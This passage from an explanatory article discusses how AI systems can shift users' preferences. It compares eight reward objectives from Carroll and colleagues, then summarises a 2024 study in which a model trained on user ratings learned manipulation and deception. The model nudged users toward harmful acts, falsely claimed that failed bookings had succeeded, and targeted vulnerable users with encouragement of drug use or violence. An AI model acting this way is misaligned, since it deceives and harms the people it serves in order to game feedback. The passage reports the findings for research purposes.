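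Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead:

| Objective | Standard used to judge each action | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at that moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's standard at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's standard at the start | Ignores later changes of mind, even good ones |
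| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping them improve on those |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current standard, but the system may not alter how standards develop | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |
| Myopic reward | The current standard, one step ahead | Ignores delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
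| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which one that is |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to have | Often leaves the system unable to do anything |

Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. One conspiracy theory is enough to convert him, and the converted Bob approves of having seen it. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human comparisons comes close to this objective, because people judge replies after reading them. People can therefore judge a reply more favorably because it flattered or misled them.

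Optimizing for Bob's initial reward protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him and will pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Optimizing for initial reward can also lead people to stop wanting what they initially wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his initial wish makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

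ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if the policy scores at least as well as having no system at all under every standard the person could come to hold. Among these policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one standard without getting worse under another. Bob's two standards disagree completely, so the system has to leave him alone. In a classroom or in therapy, where changing people may be the whole purpose, this rule could block useful help because it scored worse than no system under even one possible standard.

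Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples with no human data, but these show that each objective can fail. They also point out that the mathematics can't determine which changes are acceptable. If we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with something that is unpleasant at first and valuable later, the same influence may look like education. A designer has to judge whether the person's new standard is better, or ask them in advance what kinds of change they would welcome.

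This is also a problem for the remedies described earlier. Son and colleagues compare their method with privileged reward, because it treats current preferences as most important. It also resembles initial reward, because the finished model serves people according to preferences they expressed earlier. If a chatbot has already changed its users, discounting their old comparisons removes the evidence of what they wanted before. Regular retraining has the same weakness, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

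### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a safety-trained language model further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether such influence would appear. They repeatedly collected ratings of the model's replies and trained it on them. Other language models played the users who gave the ratings.

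One group of simulated users was deciding whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks and nudge users towards trying it. This is close to Bob's case, because the model's advice changed the users, who then gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up was unrealistic.

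In another task, the model tried to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. The feedback improved because users had a false picture of what had happened, which can occur without any change in what they want.

The researchers also tested what happens when only a few users are vulnerable. In therapy-like conversations, most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but some, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of drug use or violence. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still giving most other users appropriate advice. An average over all users could easily hide this behaviour.

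Two safeguards helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety training made the model look better on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

These experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the vulnerable users' reactions into the simulation. Evidence from real people is less direct, but the diverging trends in Kirk and colleagues' trials suggest that training a system on return visits could count a wish to continue as enjoyment.
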